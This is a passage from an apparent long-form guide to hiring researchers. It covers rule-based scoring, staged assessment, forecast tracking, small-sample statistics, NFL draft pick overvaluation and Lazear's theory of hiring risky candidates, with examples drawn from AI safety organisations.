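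According to Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview with Hoffman, most organisations still give managers a recommendation and leave them the decision.

### What a fixed rule leaves out

A rule uses only the facts its designer thought of, so the committee should depart from the total score if, for example, a fire alarm interrupted a candidate's task or a referee reports that the candidate invented data. But committees see special circumstances too often. If one finalist in 20 warrants an exception and the committee makes one for one finalist in four, at least four out of five of its exceptions are mistakes.

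Rules can also be unfair to people with unusual careers. A rule that awards points for publications gives none to a self-taught engineer who has no papers but built a widely used tool for examining neural networks. The better remedy is to change what the institute scores, for example by replacing "publications" with "evidence of finishing difficult research" and writing anchors that cover papers, software and unpublished reports.

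An employer with few hires can't calculate its own weights, but Kuncel and colleagues say it can take them from published validities, or ask several experts to set them in advance and average their answers. They also doubt that rules go out of date quickly, because a total score keeps most of its validity unless something that used to predict good work starts to predict bad work.

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies of assessors who combined several kinds of evidence in their heads, and found their recommendations useful. Defenders of judgement can cite this finding. An average validity of 0.28 is also useful, but judgement can be useful and still do worse than a rule.

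The institute can use committee members' judgement without relying on it alone. Each member can give an overall rating before talking to the others, and the rule can include their average rating as one more score. Anyone who wants to overrule the total should write down the reason first, and the institute can limit itself to one exception per hiring round.

### Putting the stages in order

The institute should start with the evidence that is easiest to collect, such as whether an applicant can legally work in the country, which takes a minute to check. Reference calls should wait until there are a few finalists, because they use up the goodwill of busy people and some applicants won't apply if they have to name referees at the start. A paid trial should come last.

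Every cut saves money but loses people whom later evidence would have favoured. Suppose all 60 applicants do the work sample, only the top scorers get an interview, and the institute hires three people on the combined score. An hour with two interviewers costs about $375, including the candidate's time. With the validities above, and treating the 60 as a slice of a large pool, the results are:

| Applicants interviewed | Expected performance of the hires | Cost of interviews |
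|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | $1,100 |
| 6 | 0.87 | $2,300 |
| 12 | 0.94 | $4,500 |
| 20 | 0.96 | $7,500 |
| 60 | 0.97 | $22,500 |

Going from six to 12 interviews gains about $12,000 a year across the three hires and costs about $2,300. Going from 12 to 20 is still worth doing, since it gains roughly $4,500 a year for $3,000. The last 40 interviews cost $15,000 and gain only about $2,000 a year.

Some individual outcomes are worse than these averages suggest. An applicant who scored −0.2 on the task but would have scored +2.5 in the interview has a forecast of +0.84, compared with +0.58 for someone with +1.0 on both. Any of these cuts would reject the first applicant before the interview.

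The institute should also keep the early marks in the final total, because committees tend to forget them when the interviews are fresh in their minds. A finalist with +2.0 on the task and +1.0 in the interview has a higher forecast (+0.80) than one with +0.9 and +1.5 (+0.73), but a committee that looked only at the interviews would choose the second.

### Keeping records that can reveal mistakes

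To find out whether its hiring process works, the institute has to save the scores of all applicants, including those it rejects, before it makes an offer. Otherwise, people will later think they had doubts about whoever turned out badly.

Committee members should also record forecasts. Kuncel and colleagues recommend specific predictions that someone can later check, especially for rare and complex jobs. For example, a member might give a 70% chance that the new researcher will finish a first project within a year without someone else taking it over. The institute can score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a member with a higher average would have scored better that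 way. Several forecasts about each hire provide data faster than a single yearly rating, though they aren't independent.

The person who rates a researcher's performance shouldn't know the researcher's hiring scores. The supervisor has often sat on the hiring committee, so the institute needs a second rater who joined later or works elsewhere.

People the institute didn't hire can provide evidence too. Three years after the interviews, someone who hasn't seen the scores could rate the public work of everyone who was interviewed. Comparing hired and rejected candidates directly would be unfair, because the institute gave its hires time, colleagues and computers. Comparing rejected candidates with those who declined an offer avoids this problem, since neither group worked there. This comparison is still imperfect, because people who decline often have a better job to go to. The institute should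 tell applicants about the follow-up when they apply.

The institute can test the first cut cheaply by interviewing a few people who failed it. It could interview the top ten on the work sample and two others chosen at random from the next 20, without telling the interviewers which are which. Over time, it will learn whether the cut is rejecting good candidates. The two extra interviews cost $750. MATS did something similar in 2026 when it sent mentors more than a hundred lower-scoring applicants, and the mentors wanted some of them.

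### How little a few hires can show

Statisticians calculate the uncertainty of a correlation *r* by converting it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% level, a study needs *z* to be about 2.8 standard errors. That requires

*n* = 3 + (2.8/*z*)²

For a correlation of 0.3, *z* is 0.31, which gives the earlier figure of about 85 people. If the institute has hired only the top 5% on the test itself, range restriction reduces the correlation to about 0.12. The institute would then need more than 500 hires, which would take well over a century at three a year.

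With ten hires and an observed correlation of 0.3 between test scores and later performance, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.8. The test could therefore predict performance very well, not predict it at all, or favor candidates who go on to perform worse.

The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, ran an unusually careful hiring round for one research analyst and one operations analyst. It received 66 applications. Staff removed names, marked all the answers to one question before moving to the next, converted the results to standard scores and added them up. They also gave everyone a reasoning test and later compared the results with applicants' other scores up to and including the interviews. The correlation was 0.79 for operations and 0.19 for research.

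These correlations are too uncertain to show that reasoning ability matters for operations and not for research. The first comes from four people, with a confidence interval from about −0.7 to nearly 1, and the second comes from six, with an interval from about −0.7 to +0.9.

One of the 13 questions on the application form, about times when applicants had deliberately improved themselves, correlated at −0.74 with the research work test. With about nine people and 13 unrelated questions, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one correlation will be that strong by luck. The Foundation declined to draw conclusions from these numbers and pointed out that none of them measured job performance.

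A student group at Yale ran a fellowship that introduced students to effective altruism, and checked whether its selection process predicted who stayed involved. Organisers ranked applicants after an interview and admitted about 15 in each cohort. Later they ranked the fellows by engagement, with future presidents of the group at the top and dropouts at the bottom. In four cohorts, the correlations between the two rankings were −0.23, +0.10, +0.01 and −0.07. The organisers concluded that their scores hadn't predicted engagement, withdrew their advice that other groups should be selective, and planned to admit everyone above a basic standard.

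Their data can't show whether the interviews predicted performance very well or not at all, even though all four results are near zero. Pooling the cohorts, each weighted by the precision its published margin of error implies, gives a correlation of about −0.04, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.30. This estimate covers only admitted fellows. If the group admitted the better half of those it interviewed, a correlation of 0.30 among fellows would correspond to about 0.46 among all interviewees, as good as the best combination of a work sample and an interview.

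The organisers replied that in some cohorts they had rejected only a minority of applicants. They couldn't compare fellows with rejected applicants, because hardly any of those rejected had further contact with the group, and the fellowship itself probably makes people more engaged. One autumn they admitted everyone they interviewed, which is the right way to test whether their assessments predict performance.

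The group's decision to be less selective was reasonable even though the data were inconclusive. Interviews and scoring took a lot of time, and because volunteers led the discussions, each additional fellow required few extra resources. An institute that can pay only three salaries would still have to choose among its 60 applicants, even with the same uncertainty.

An institute can, however, work with others. If ten institutes used the same task and rating form, and each hired three people a year, they would have 90 hires after three years. They would need more hires to allow for range restriction, but they could get a useful answer within about a decade.

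A single institute can learn about reliability much sooner, because two graders mark every applicant's task. If the two graders' marks for 60 applicants correlate at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.67, which is narrow enough to show that the marking guide needs work before the next round.

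## Overconfidence in picking stars: professional sports drafts

An institute that hires three people a year will struggle to tell whether it overrates its favourite candidates. Professional sports teams provide much better evidence, because anyone can look up how a player's career went. Economists have used these records to test whether experienced employers with a lot of money at stake still overpay for the candidate they like best.

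Most of the research concerns the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football. Nearly all its new players come from university teams, and the league assigns them through an annual *draft*. The team with the worst record in the previous season chooses first, the champion chooses last, and this order repeats for seven rounds. A player can sign only with the team that drafted him, usually for four or five years. Teams can also trade their picks, and according to Vanderbilt Business' *Does the NFL Draft Actually Promote Competitive Balance* (2024), they traded 39% of them between 2002 and 2021.

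Teams watch prospects play the same game for several years at university, then test them physically and mentally for two days. Teams make similar choices every spring, and they can see how the players they passed over perform for other teams, which few employers can do. If experts can learn to pick stars anywhere, they should be able to do it in a draft.

### The price of choosing early

In 2004 the New York Giants had the fourth pick and wanted a quarterback, the player who throws most of the passes. *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League* (Massey and Thaler, 2005) describes the two trades the team reportedly considered. It could get Eli Manning, whom it thought the best prospect, by giving three extra picks to the team with the first pick. Or it could move down to seventh, receive an extra pick, and expect to get Ben Roethlisberger, by consensus the third-best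 quarterback. Choosing Manning over Roethlisberger therefore meant having four fewer picks. The Giants chose Manning, and both men later won the championship game, the Super Bowl, twice.

One pair of players proves little, so Massey and Thaler (2013), in *The Loser's Curse*, estimated the usual price from 313 trades of picks between 1983 and 2008. They assumed that the two sides of each trade were worth the same, and looked for the curve that came closest to making this true. If the first pick is worth 1, the pick in position *t* is worth

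exp(−0.146 × (*t* − 1)^0.698)

On this curve, the tenth pick is worth 0.51 and the eleventh 0.48, so a team could trade the first pick for those two. The last pick of the first round, the 32nd, is worth 0.20.

The curve fits the trades very closely because teams use a price list known as The Chart. Mike McCoy, a part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys, drew it up in 1991 from recent trades. He wanted to describe what teams were paying and didn't try to work out what the picks were worth. The Chart spread as Cowboys staff moved to other teams.

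### What the picks were worth

The league caps each team's total pay ($128 million in 2009), so money spent on one player isn't available for another. Massey and Thaler therefore measured a pick by its *surplus value*, what the player's performance is worth minus what he costs.

Massey and Thaler sorted every player's season into five levels: out of the league, on a team but starting no games, starting 1 to 13 of the 16 games, starting at least 14, and selected for the Pro Bowl, an all-star game. To value each level, they estimated how pay depended on position and the previous five seasons for players in their sixth to eighth years, who had been free to negotiate with any team. A season on a team without a start was worth about $0.9 million, a season as a regular starter $4.8 million, and a Pro Bowl season $8.2 million. They then applied these values to newly drafted players' first five seasons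 and subtracted what those players were paid.

| Per player per season, 1994–2008 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of performance | $4.10 million | $2.53 million |
| Average pay | $3.08 million | $1.36 million |
| Average surplus | $1.02 million | $1.17 million |
| Median surplus | $0.46 million | $0.76 million |

Players chosen earlier performed better on average. But pay fell faster than performance in later picks, so the surplus rose by about $25,000 with each successive pick in the first round. The first pick had the lowest surplus in the round. Massey and Thaler call this the loser's curse, because the league gives that pick to its worst team as a reward. On their price curve, teams valued the average first-round pick at about 3.6 second-round picks when trading.

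These dollar values depend on many assumptions, so they also ran a test that didn't put a dollar value on performance. For each first-round pick from 1991 to 2004, they listed the pairs of later picks that together had about the same value on The Chart. The pairs averaged 5.4 more starts per season than the original pick. At 29 of the 32 draft positions, the pairs had at least as many Pro Bowl selections, or fewer by a margin that could have been chance. Two players should start more games than one, but even the better player of the pair beat the original pick slightly more often than he lost to him, 48% of the time against 40%. A player counted as better if he had more starts or Pro Bowls and no fewer of the other.

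Their evidence on winning is weaker. Teams that made good trades by this measure later won more games, but over the whole period a team one standard deviation better at trading won only about 0.3 more games a season, and the result was barely statistically significant.

Later data also suggest that The Chart is too steep. Hadley, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining the draft pick valuation in the National Football League*, used a measure of players' whole careers for the drafts from 1993 to 2012. The last pick of the first round produced about 56% as much as the first pick, compared with 20% on The Chart. Players for whom a team had traded up in the first round did worse than others chosen at the same point. (Massey and Thaler found no difference, and an earlier study by Hersch and Pelkowski found that such players did better, so this last result is uncertain.)

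### How often the earlier choice is better

A team that trades up for a particular player must believe he will be clearly better than the next one available at his position. Massey and Thaler found that the earlier pick did better 52% of the time, using measures such as games started. *The argument against trading up in the draft*, an ESPN article, gives 53% across the draft and 58% for first-round players.

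The 52% figure is compatible with teams having some real ability to judge players, because small differences between consecutive picks can add up. If performance follows a bell curve, 52% implies an expected gap of about 0.07 standard deviations between one player and the next at his position. Ten such gaps would add up to 0.7, and the earlier player would then be better about 69% of the time.

The institute's tests would give similar results. With 60 applicants and a validity of 0.4, the top scorer will do better than the runner-up about 55% of the time, and the runner-up will do better than the person in third place about 53% of the time. A test can be useful overall and still be close to a coin toss for choosing between neighbours on the list, so it is a mistake to pay a lot for someone ranked one place higher.

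Teams also seem to be about equally good at drafting. Massey (2011), in *Flipping Coins in the War Room*, suggests that people mistake mostly lucky runs for skill. Paine, in *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft*, reports that a player's place in the draft predicts his career, but that teams that found bargains in the past are no more likely to find them again. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *For Wharton professor Cade Massey, the NFL Draft is a crapshoot* (2013), Massey accepts that teams have skill, since early picks do better, but says he can't see a difference in skill between teams. Similarly, an institute whose last three hires turned out well has little reason to think it judges people better than its rivals.

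### Why teams might pay too much

Massey and Thaler had predicted the overpricing from research on judgement. People tend to make forecasts that are too extreme, because they don't adjust them far enough toward the average. In their first five years, first-round players had more seasons without a single start (15.3%) than Pro Bowl seasons (12.8%), so a team should be cautious about forecasting stardom for anyone. Scouts nevertheless predicted exceptional careers more often than players had them. Among the players scouts expected to be superstars, those with higher ratings did no better.

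More information can make people overconfident. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, people read a patient's file in four parts and predicted his behaviour after each one. Their accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose sharply. Teams collect information on prospects for years, mostly about the players at the top of the list.

Competition has a similar effect. When many teams want the same player, the one that overestimates him most will usually give up the most to get him, which is known as the winner's curse. Teams may also assume that their rivals share their opinion of a player, and trade up for someone who would still have been available later. Managers may also trade up to avoid the public regret of passing over a future star. Each of these explanations implies that teams will give up too much for early picks, so we can't tell from the trades which matters most.

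A few clever teams can't correct the overvaluation of top picks. Investors can bet against an overpriced share, but a team can profit from an overvalued first pick only if it has that pick to trade away, and well-run teams rarely finish last and earn it. Managers who follow the Chart are also protected from blame, since nobody can accuse them of a bad deal if they traded at the standard rate.

### Brill and Wyner's reply

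Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, think the prices may be rational. Massey and Thaler judge a pick by its average surplus, but a team that wants to win the Super Bowl may care mostly about finding one of the few players who could transform its chances. Early picks are much better for that than their average surplus suggests, because the spread of outcomes also shrinks as the draft goes on. An early pick may become a star or a failure, while nearly all late picks achieve little.

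Suppose players taken with an early pick have an average value of 6 and a standard deviation of 5, and those taken with a later pick have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. On average, the early pick is worth 1.5 times as much. But if values follow a bell curve and only players above 10 count as elite, the early pick has a 21% chance of producing an elite player and the later pick has a 2.3% chance, a ratio of nine. If both had a standard deviation of 5, the ratio would be only 1.8, so most of the difference comes from the later pick's smaller standard deviation.

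Zilberman and Brill (2024), in *Expected value curves don't tell the full story*, explain the method using a simpler version of the model. They measure a player's performance by the yearly pay in his second contract, as a share of the salary cap. They estimate the full range of outcomes for each draft pick and value the pick by the probability that its player exceeds some threshold. The value of picks declines more steeply over the draft when the threshold is higher.

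Brill and Wyner repeated Massey and Thaler's analysis for players drafted from 2013 to 2023 and looked for the threshold that best matched the prices in trades. The best match was 19.7% of the pay limit, or about $49 million a year if the limit were $250 million. With this threshold, the managers' trades look sensible.

The argument also depends on a strong assumption about what teams value. Only eight of the 65 quarterbacks in the data reached the threshold, and nobody at any other position did. Under this value function, then, a pick is worth something only if it might produce one of the best-paid quarterbacks. An outstanding player at any other position is worth nothing, as is a very good quarterback just below the threshold. Teams can't really believe this, since they spend early picks on other positions every year.

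One partial defence is that a pick's trade value depends on the team that wants it most, which may often be a team in need of a quarterback. But then the first pick should trade for much more in years with a promising quarterback, and The Chart gives it the same value every year. Zilberman and Brill accept that valuing only elite players won't suit every team, such as one that already has a great quarterback.

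Brill and Wyner also chose the threshold because it matched what teams give up for picks. A good fit therefore shows that some set of goals would justify those trades, but not that teams have those goals. That would need separate evidence, such as how much an elite player raises a team's chance of winning the title. Zilberman and Brill point out that two quarterbacks, Tom Brady and Patrick Mahomes, won seven of ten recent Super Bowls. This supports the idea that a few players matter enormously, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the first pick, since Mahomes was picked tenth in his draft and Brady 199th.

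Massey and Thaler had tested a milder form of the objection. They doubled the value of the about seven players each season who made all three main lists of the year's best, and the surplus still rose through the first round. They also doubt that one player can matter so much on a team of 53 with 22 regular starters. A preference for stars is easier to defend in basketball, where each team has only five players on court.

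The rules on pay have changed since their data ended in 2008. A 2011 agreement capped the salaries of first-round picks, according to the sports analysis site Per Thirty-Six. The first pick in 2010 signed for $78 million over six years, or $13 million a year. A recent first pick will earn about $49 million over four years, according to Shaffer and Shaffer in The Sport Journal. That is slightly less per year, even though the limit on team pay has more than doubled.

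Cheaper early picks weaken the loser's curse. If first-round pay in the table were half as high, the average surplus would be about $2.6 million in the first round, or 2.2 times that in the second, which is still below the ratio of 3.6 in the trades. So the first pick may no longer be the worst in its round, but the evidence that teams give up too much to move up is stronger. A team that badly needs a quarterback may have a good reason to trade up at The Chart's rates, but most other teams probably don't.

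### What scouts look at and what predicts

Prospects run a timed 40-yard sprint and have traditionally taken the Wonderlic, a short cognitive test. Shaffer and Shaffer cite several studies in which performance at university predicted professional performance better than physical tests did, though they describe the evidence on athletic tests as mixed. This fits the findings on work samples, since a university match closely resembles the job. Range restriction probably hides some of the value of the physical tests, because slow players rarely get far enough to take them.

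The economists Berri and Simmons reported in *Catching a draft* (2011) that teams' draft-day evaluations of quarterbacks correlated only weakly with later performance, and that many of the factors that raised a quarterback's draft position were unrelated to how he later played. But most quarterbacks drafted late hardly ever play, and the few who do have impressed their coaches in training, so comparing only those who play makes draft position look less informative than it was.

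Counting games started avoids this problem but creates the opposite one, because the team decides who starts. In the 1990s Staw and Hoang found that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after allowing for how well they played. Camerer and Weber re-examined the data in 1999 and found a weaker effect. If football teams do the same, some players start only because the team has already used early picks on them, and the 52% is slightly too high. A research institute can make the same mistake by giving its favourite hire the best project and the most computing time, then taking the results as proof that it chose well.

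### What carries over to hiring researchers

The draft is most useful to a research employer for thinking about price. Suppose the institute's favourite has a standard score of 2.3 and the runner-up 1.9, about what would be expected for the top two of 60. In the lognormal model, with a correlation of 0.4 between scores and log output and *s* = 1, the favourite's expected output is 17% higher than the runner-up's. Suppose also that an AI company wants the favourite, so the institute would have to pay $225,000 instead of $150,000.

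Whether the extra $75,000 is worth paying depends on the value of the research. If an average applicant's work would be worth $150,000 a year, the favourite's expected advantage over the runner-up is worth about $51,000, which is less than the extra cost. If it would be worth $450,000, the advantage is worth about $154,000, and the institute should pay unless the money could do more good elsewhere. This choice is harder to see in the draft because the league largely fixes what each pick earns, so teams compete by giving up other picks.

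Brill and Wyner's argument applies here too. In the same model, the favourite has about a 10% chance of producing more than five times the average applicant's output, compared with 7% for the runner-up. An institute that cared only about such researchers would value the favourite nearly 40% more highly than the runner-up, instead of 17%. But an all-or-nothing goal makes less sense in research than in football, where only one team can win the Super Bowl. Two good researchers can both produce useful findings, unless the problem is one that only an extraordinary person could solve.

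Football teams also get much better feedback. Cameras record every play from several angles, and a team knows within a few seasons whether a choice worked out. Massey and Thaler argue that if these teams still misjudge their own skill, companies choosing chief executives are unlikely to do better. The same seems true of research employers, who see little of a candidate's earlier work firsthand and may wait years to learn what a project was worth. However, this is an inference from a very different job, and nobody has measured how much research employers overpay for their first choice.

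## Hiring uncertain candidates when a poor match can end

The institute may be unable to outbid an AI company for the candidate it most wants, but it might find someone just as good among applicants whom other employers consider too risky. Suppose the last two candidates for a post are a researcher with five solid papers on similar problems and a physicist who has never worked in the field but did a brilliant work sample. Most employers would choose the first. In *Hiring Risky Workers*, the economist Edward Lazear (1998) argued that uncertainty about a candidate can be an advantage, because an employer can keep people who turn out well and let the others go. A risky hire is like a financial option whose holder gains if a share price rises and can abandon the option if it falls.

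### A five-year example

Suppose the safe candidate's work is worth 100 a year after salary and other costs, or 500 over five years. The physicist's work is equally likely to be worth 160 or 20 a year, which averages 90 a year, or 450 over five years. If the institute had to keep whoever it hired, she would be the worse choice.

Now suppose the institute can tell after a year how good she is, and can replace her with a safe candidate if she is poor. If she is good, the five years are worth 800. If she is poor, the institute gets 20 in the first year and 100 in each of the other four, for a total of 420. The average is 610, which is 110 more than the safe candidate offers.

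*Sorting & Investing in Employees*, the first part of a personnel economics textbook, opens with a similar choice at an investment bank. The safe banker earns the bank £1 million over ten years, and a risky one with the same average output earns it £1.9 million. Managers who are taught this example typically reject its conclusion and say they would hire more cautiously. The textbook suggests that they expect criticism for a bad hire but little for rejecting a future star, since hardly anyone will find out.

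The managers' caution is more reasonable if the employer can't judge people accurately. The table shows what the five years are worth if the institute may be mistaken about the physicist after a year:

| | Institute keeps her | Institute replaces her |
|---|---|---|
| She is good | 800 | 560 |
| She is poor | 100 | 420 |

If the institute's judgement is wrong a quarter of the time, the average falls from 610 to 540. If it is wrong 39% of the time, the average is 500 and the advantage over the safe candidate is gone.

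A quarter is a realistic error rate. In complex jobs, two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate at about 0.48, so one supervisor's rating correlates at √0.48, or 0.69, with error-free ratings. If both kinds of rating follow bell curves, the supervisor will put about 26% of people on the wrong side of the average. The rate could well be higher in research, because the supervisor is partly guessing about unfinished work.

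Deciding after two years instead of one gives the institute more evidence, but it also means another year with someone who may be doing poor work. The institute would have to cut its error rate from 25% to about 14% to get the same 540.

The example also assumes that a poor researcher still does a little good. She might instead do harm, for example by publishing a wrong result that colleagues spend months building on. If the institute's judgement is perfect, hiring the uncertain candidate is still the better choice unless a poor researcher does a net harm of more than 200 in her first year, twice what a safe researcher produces in a year. But if the judgement is wrong a quarter of the time, a net harm of just 20 a year removes the advantage, because the institute sometimes keeps a poor researcher for all five years. A second review a year later would reduce that loss.

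### When rivals bid for the star

The employer gains only if it can keep a good researcher without paying her the full value of her work. If other employers can see that the physicist is good, and she would be just as productive for them, they will bid up her pay until the extra 60 a year goes to her. Hiring her is then worth 490 on average, slightly less than hiring the safe candidate, even if the employer judges her perfectly.

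According to *Hiring Risky Workers*, the first employer to hire an uncertain candidate gains from the risk only if it has some advantage over its rivals, such as private information about her or a cost of changing jobs. Part of the uncertainty must also be about how well she suits that employer, because it gains nothing from the risk if only her general ability is uncertain.

The institute needs to keep a larger share of the extra value when its judgement is less accurate. If it never makes a mistake, keeping a twelfth of the extra 60 a year is enough to match the safe candidate. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, it has to keep more than half.

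A research institute has some of these advantages. Outsiders can't easily tell who had the idea behind a joint paper, and a researcher may do her best work on one group's problems with that group's tools. But researchers also publish, and an AI company impressed by a striking paper can offer its first author several times her salary. The institute may still think the gamble worthwhile if it cares about the whole field and she goes on to do equally useful work elsewhere. A donor may be happy to fund the discovery of good researchers even if they leave for other employers.

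### Evidence from baseball and football

*The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers* (Bollinger and Hotchkiss, 2003) tested the theory on the pay of baseball players, excluding pitchers, from 1987 to 1993. Early in his major-league career, a player could negotiate only with the team that held his contract. Later he could become a free agent and negotiate with any team. If the theory is right, teams should pay extra for unpredictable players only while those players can't negotiate with other teams.

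Bollinger and Hotchkiss measured how much each player's results, such as hits and home runs, varied from season to season. Among players tied to a team, those whose results varied one standard deviation more than average earned 7% more than equally good players with average variation. The premium grew with the number of seasons played. Bollinger and Hotchkiss take more seasons played as a sign of a longer career ahead. For free agents, the estimated premium was smaller and could have been due to chance.

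This fits the theory, but the difference between the two groups' estimates is small enough to be due to chance. Oyer and Schaefer (2010), in *Personnel Economics*, raise a more basic objection. In Lazear's theory, risky workers earn more because employers compete for them, and nobody could compete for the tied players. The premium might instead come from the arbitration process that settled some of their salaries.

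Oyer and Schaefer also discuss a study of the NFL draft by Hendricks, DeBrock and Koenker (2003). Teams know less about players from minor college teams, who have faced weaker opponents. Among early picks, these players had better careers than players from well-known colleges, but among late picks they had worse ones. Teams apparently wanted unusually strong evidence before spending an early pick on an unfamiliar player, and were more willing to take a risk late in the draft, when they had less to lose. An institute might similarly choose a safe candidate for its most important post and a riskier candidate for a junior post.

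These studies show at most that employers value uncertainty in some situations, not that employers who take more risks end up with better staff.

### Why unproven people get too few chances

When other employers can see how good a worker is as soon as someone hires them, the first employer pays for the discovery and the worker gets most of the benefit. A novice could make up for this by accepting very low pay at first, but minimum wages and a lack of savings often prevent it. Employers therefore try too few unproven people and compete for those who already have a record. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, summarises Terviö (2009) as arguing that this could make pay too high and employment too low among chief executives and entertainers.

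Pallais tested the idea in low-paid work on oDesk, a website for hiring remote workers. She advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs, and 3,767 applicants asked for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and publicly rated their work. Some who did well also got a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality.

Among people who had never had a job on the site, 12% of those she turned down found work there in the next two months, and they earned $10 on average. Of the novices who got one of her jobs and were due only a standard comment, 30% found more work, and they earned $27 on average, not counting her job. People with earlier jobs on the site gained nothing measurable from the standard comment, presumably because employers already knew how good they were, but the detailed comments raised their average earnings from $101 to $187.

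The workers seem to have benefited from the information in Pallais's reviews. Ten hours of typing teach people very little, and the workers she hired found no more work than the control group while other employers could see that she had hired them but couldn't yet see her rating. But a comment revealing that a worker had missed the deadline cut their later earnings by $35 on average.

Pallais spent about $17 per worker, and being hired raised a worker's earnings over two months by about $20 on average. Some of that gain may have come at the expense of other workers on the site, but total employment rose in the kinds of work the experiment affected most. She estimates that the benefits to the whole market exceeded the costs, even though nobody used the data her workers typed in.

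Ten hours of research reveal much less about a candidate than ten hours of data entry at $3 an hour, and a proper research trial costs thousands of times as much. But the incentive problem is the same. Because a research fellowship gives newcomers a record that every employer can see, no single employer has much reason to pay for one, though donors might.

An employer can also take chances on uncertain candidates when it chooses whom to interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied these choices at a large American company, for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. They built one algorithm that picked the applicants most likely to be hired, based on data about past applicants. Another algorithm gave extra credit for uncertainty by scoring each applicant at the top of the estimated range for their chance of being hired. It would choose an applicant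 with a 25% chance, give or take 10 points, over one with a 30% chance, give or take 2. It then updated its estimates using the outcomes of the applicants it picked.

Li and colleagues estimate that the company would have hired 27% of the exploring algorithm's picks and 32% of the other algorithm's, compared with 10% of those its recruiters chose. The exploring algorithm would also have raised the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9% to 24%, while the other would have lowered it to 4%. These are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms preferred. Li and colleagues also measured success by whether the company hired someone, and they had performance ratings for only a small group of those hired.

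Assessing an uncertain candidate costs much less than employing one. Interviewing one more applicant costs the institute about $375, and a five-day trial costs about $7,000 per finalist, while a year's employment costs at least $150,000. Similarly, the firms Kuhnen and Oyer studied were more willing to take newcomers as summer interns than as permanent staff. The institute could reserve two of its twelve interviews for applicants whose records are hard to interpret, such as the physicist, and hire only those who still look promising.

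### What a small research group risks

AI safety organisations mostly avoid such risks. In late 2025 MATS Research, the organisation behind the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others has made employers extremely selective. Many hire only people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. They feel they can't risk a bad hire. These are one interviewer's impressions, and MATS has an interest in finding that employers value fellowships, but the shortage of supervisors is a plausible explanation.

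Supervision is easy to overlook. Suppose a senior researcher's work is worth 200 a year, and the physicist needs one more day a week of her time than the safe candidate would. That uses up work worth 40 in the first year, which cancels all the advantage that remains when the institute's judgement is wrong a quarter of the time. An uncertain candidate who can work independently is therefore a much better choice than one who can't.

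Managers may also be reluctant to dismiss people. In a group of eight, they would be dismissing someone they have lunch with every day, and the others may start to worry about their own jobs. If the institute is again wrong a quarter of the time and dismisses only half of the people it judges to be poor, the uncertain candidate is worth 495 on average, slightly less than the safe one. An institute that has never dismissed anyone shouldn't assume it will dismiss its next risky hire if the match is poor. It could make the decision easier by offering a one-year contract and asking for a positive case to extend it.

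Keeping a weak researcher can also hurt morale, since colleagues have to redo that person's work and may wonder why they bother to be careful themselves.

Dismissal also can't undo some kinds of damage. Firing a researcher who leaked a confidential method doesn't make it secret again, and a misleading paper stays in circulation after its author leaves. Lazear's argument depends on losses stopping when employment ends, so it supports taking a chance on someone whose ability is uncertain, but not on someone whose honesty is uncertain. When a new researcher's ability is in doubt, the institute can limit the damage by having a colleague check her results before publication and by waiting a few months before giving her access to sensitive work.

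The good outcome may be far higher than 160 if research output is as unequal as the lognormal model suggests. Suppose the physicist has a one-in-ten chance of producing 500 a year and will otherwise produce 50. Her average is 95, still below the safe candidate's, but if the institute can judge her perfectly after a year, the gamble is worth 655. Nine times out of ten, though, the institute will lose 50 and have to hire again. Even after ten such hires, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them was exceptional, and a small institute could easily run out of money or patience before it finds someone who is.

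Employers also disagree about how long they need to judge someone. Some of those MATS interviewed said three-month fellowships are often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Four weeks may be enough to reject someone who clearly can't do the work, but employers learn little about independence in that time. The institute could use a short trial to decide whether to hire someone it is unsure about, then use the first year to decide whether to keep them.

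### When dismissal is slow or expensive

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason, though not for a discriminatory one. In Britain, employees can generally claim unfair dismissal only after a qualifying period, which is due to fall from two years to six months in January 2027. Once an employee has qualified, the employer needs a fair reason, such as poor performance, and has to follow a fair procedure. That normally means explaining the problem, giving warnings and allowing time to improve.

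If a British institute reviews new researchers after a year, the review currently comes before most of this protection applies. From 2027, the institute will have to follow the full procedure or decide within six months. Deciding early limits the time spent with a poor researcher, so it would be better if it were nearly as accurate. But if it raises the error rate from 25% to 35%, the uncertain candidate's value falls from 540 to about 520. The institute dismisses half of its uncertain hires in this example, so keeping the one-year review is better as long as the full procedure reduces value by less than about 40 per dismissal, or five months of a safe researcher's work. A fixed-term contract doesn't avoid the problem, because British law treats a decision not to renew one as a dismissal.

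Stronger protection against dismissal makes employers more cautious about whom they hire. Oyer and Schaefer argue that it should particularly hurt younger workers, because employers know least about them. In earlier work, they studied a 1991 American law that made it more expensive to dismiss people from certain protected groups. The law seems to have changed how pay rose with experience for some of those groups. They call this only an indirect test of Lazear's theory.

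### The cost to the person who has to leave

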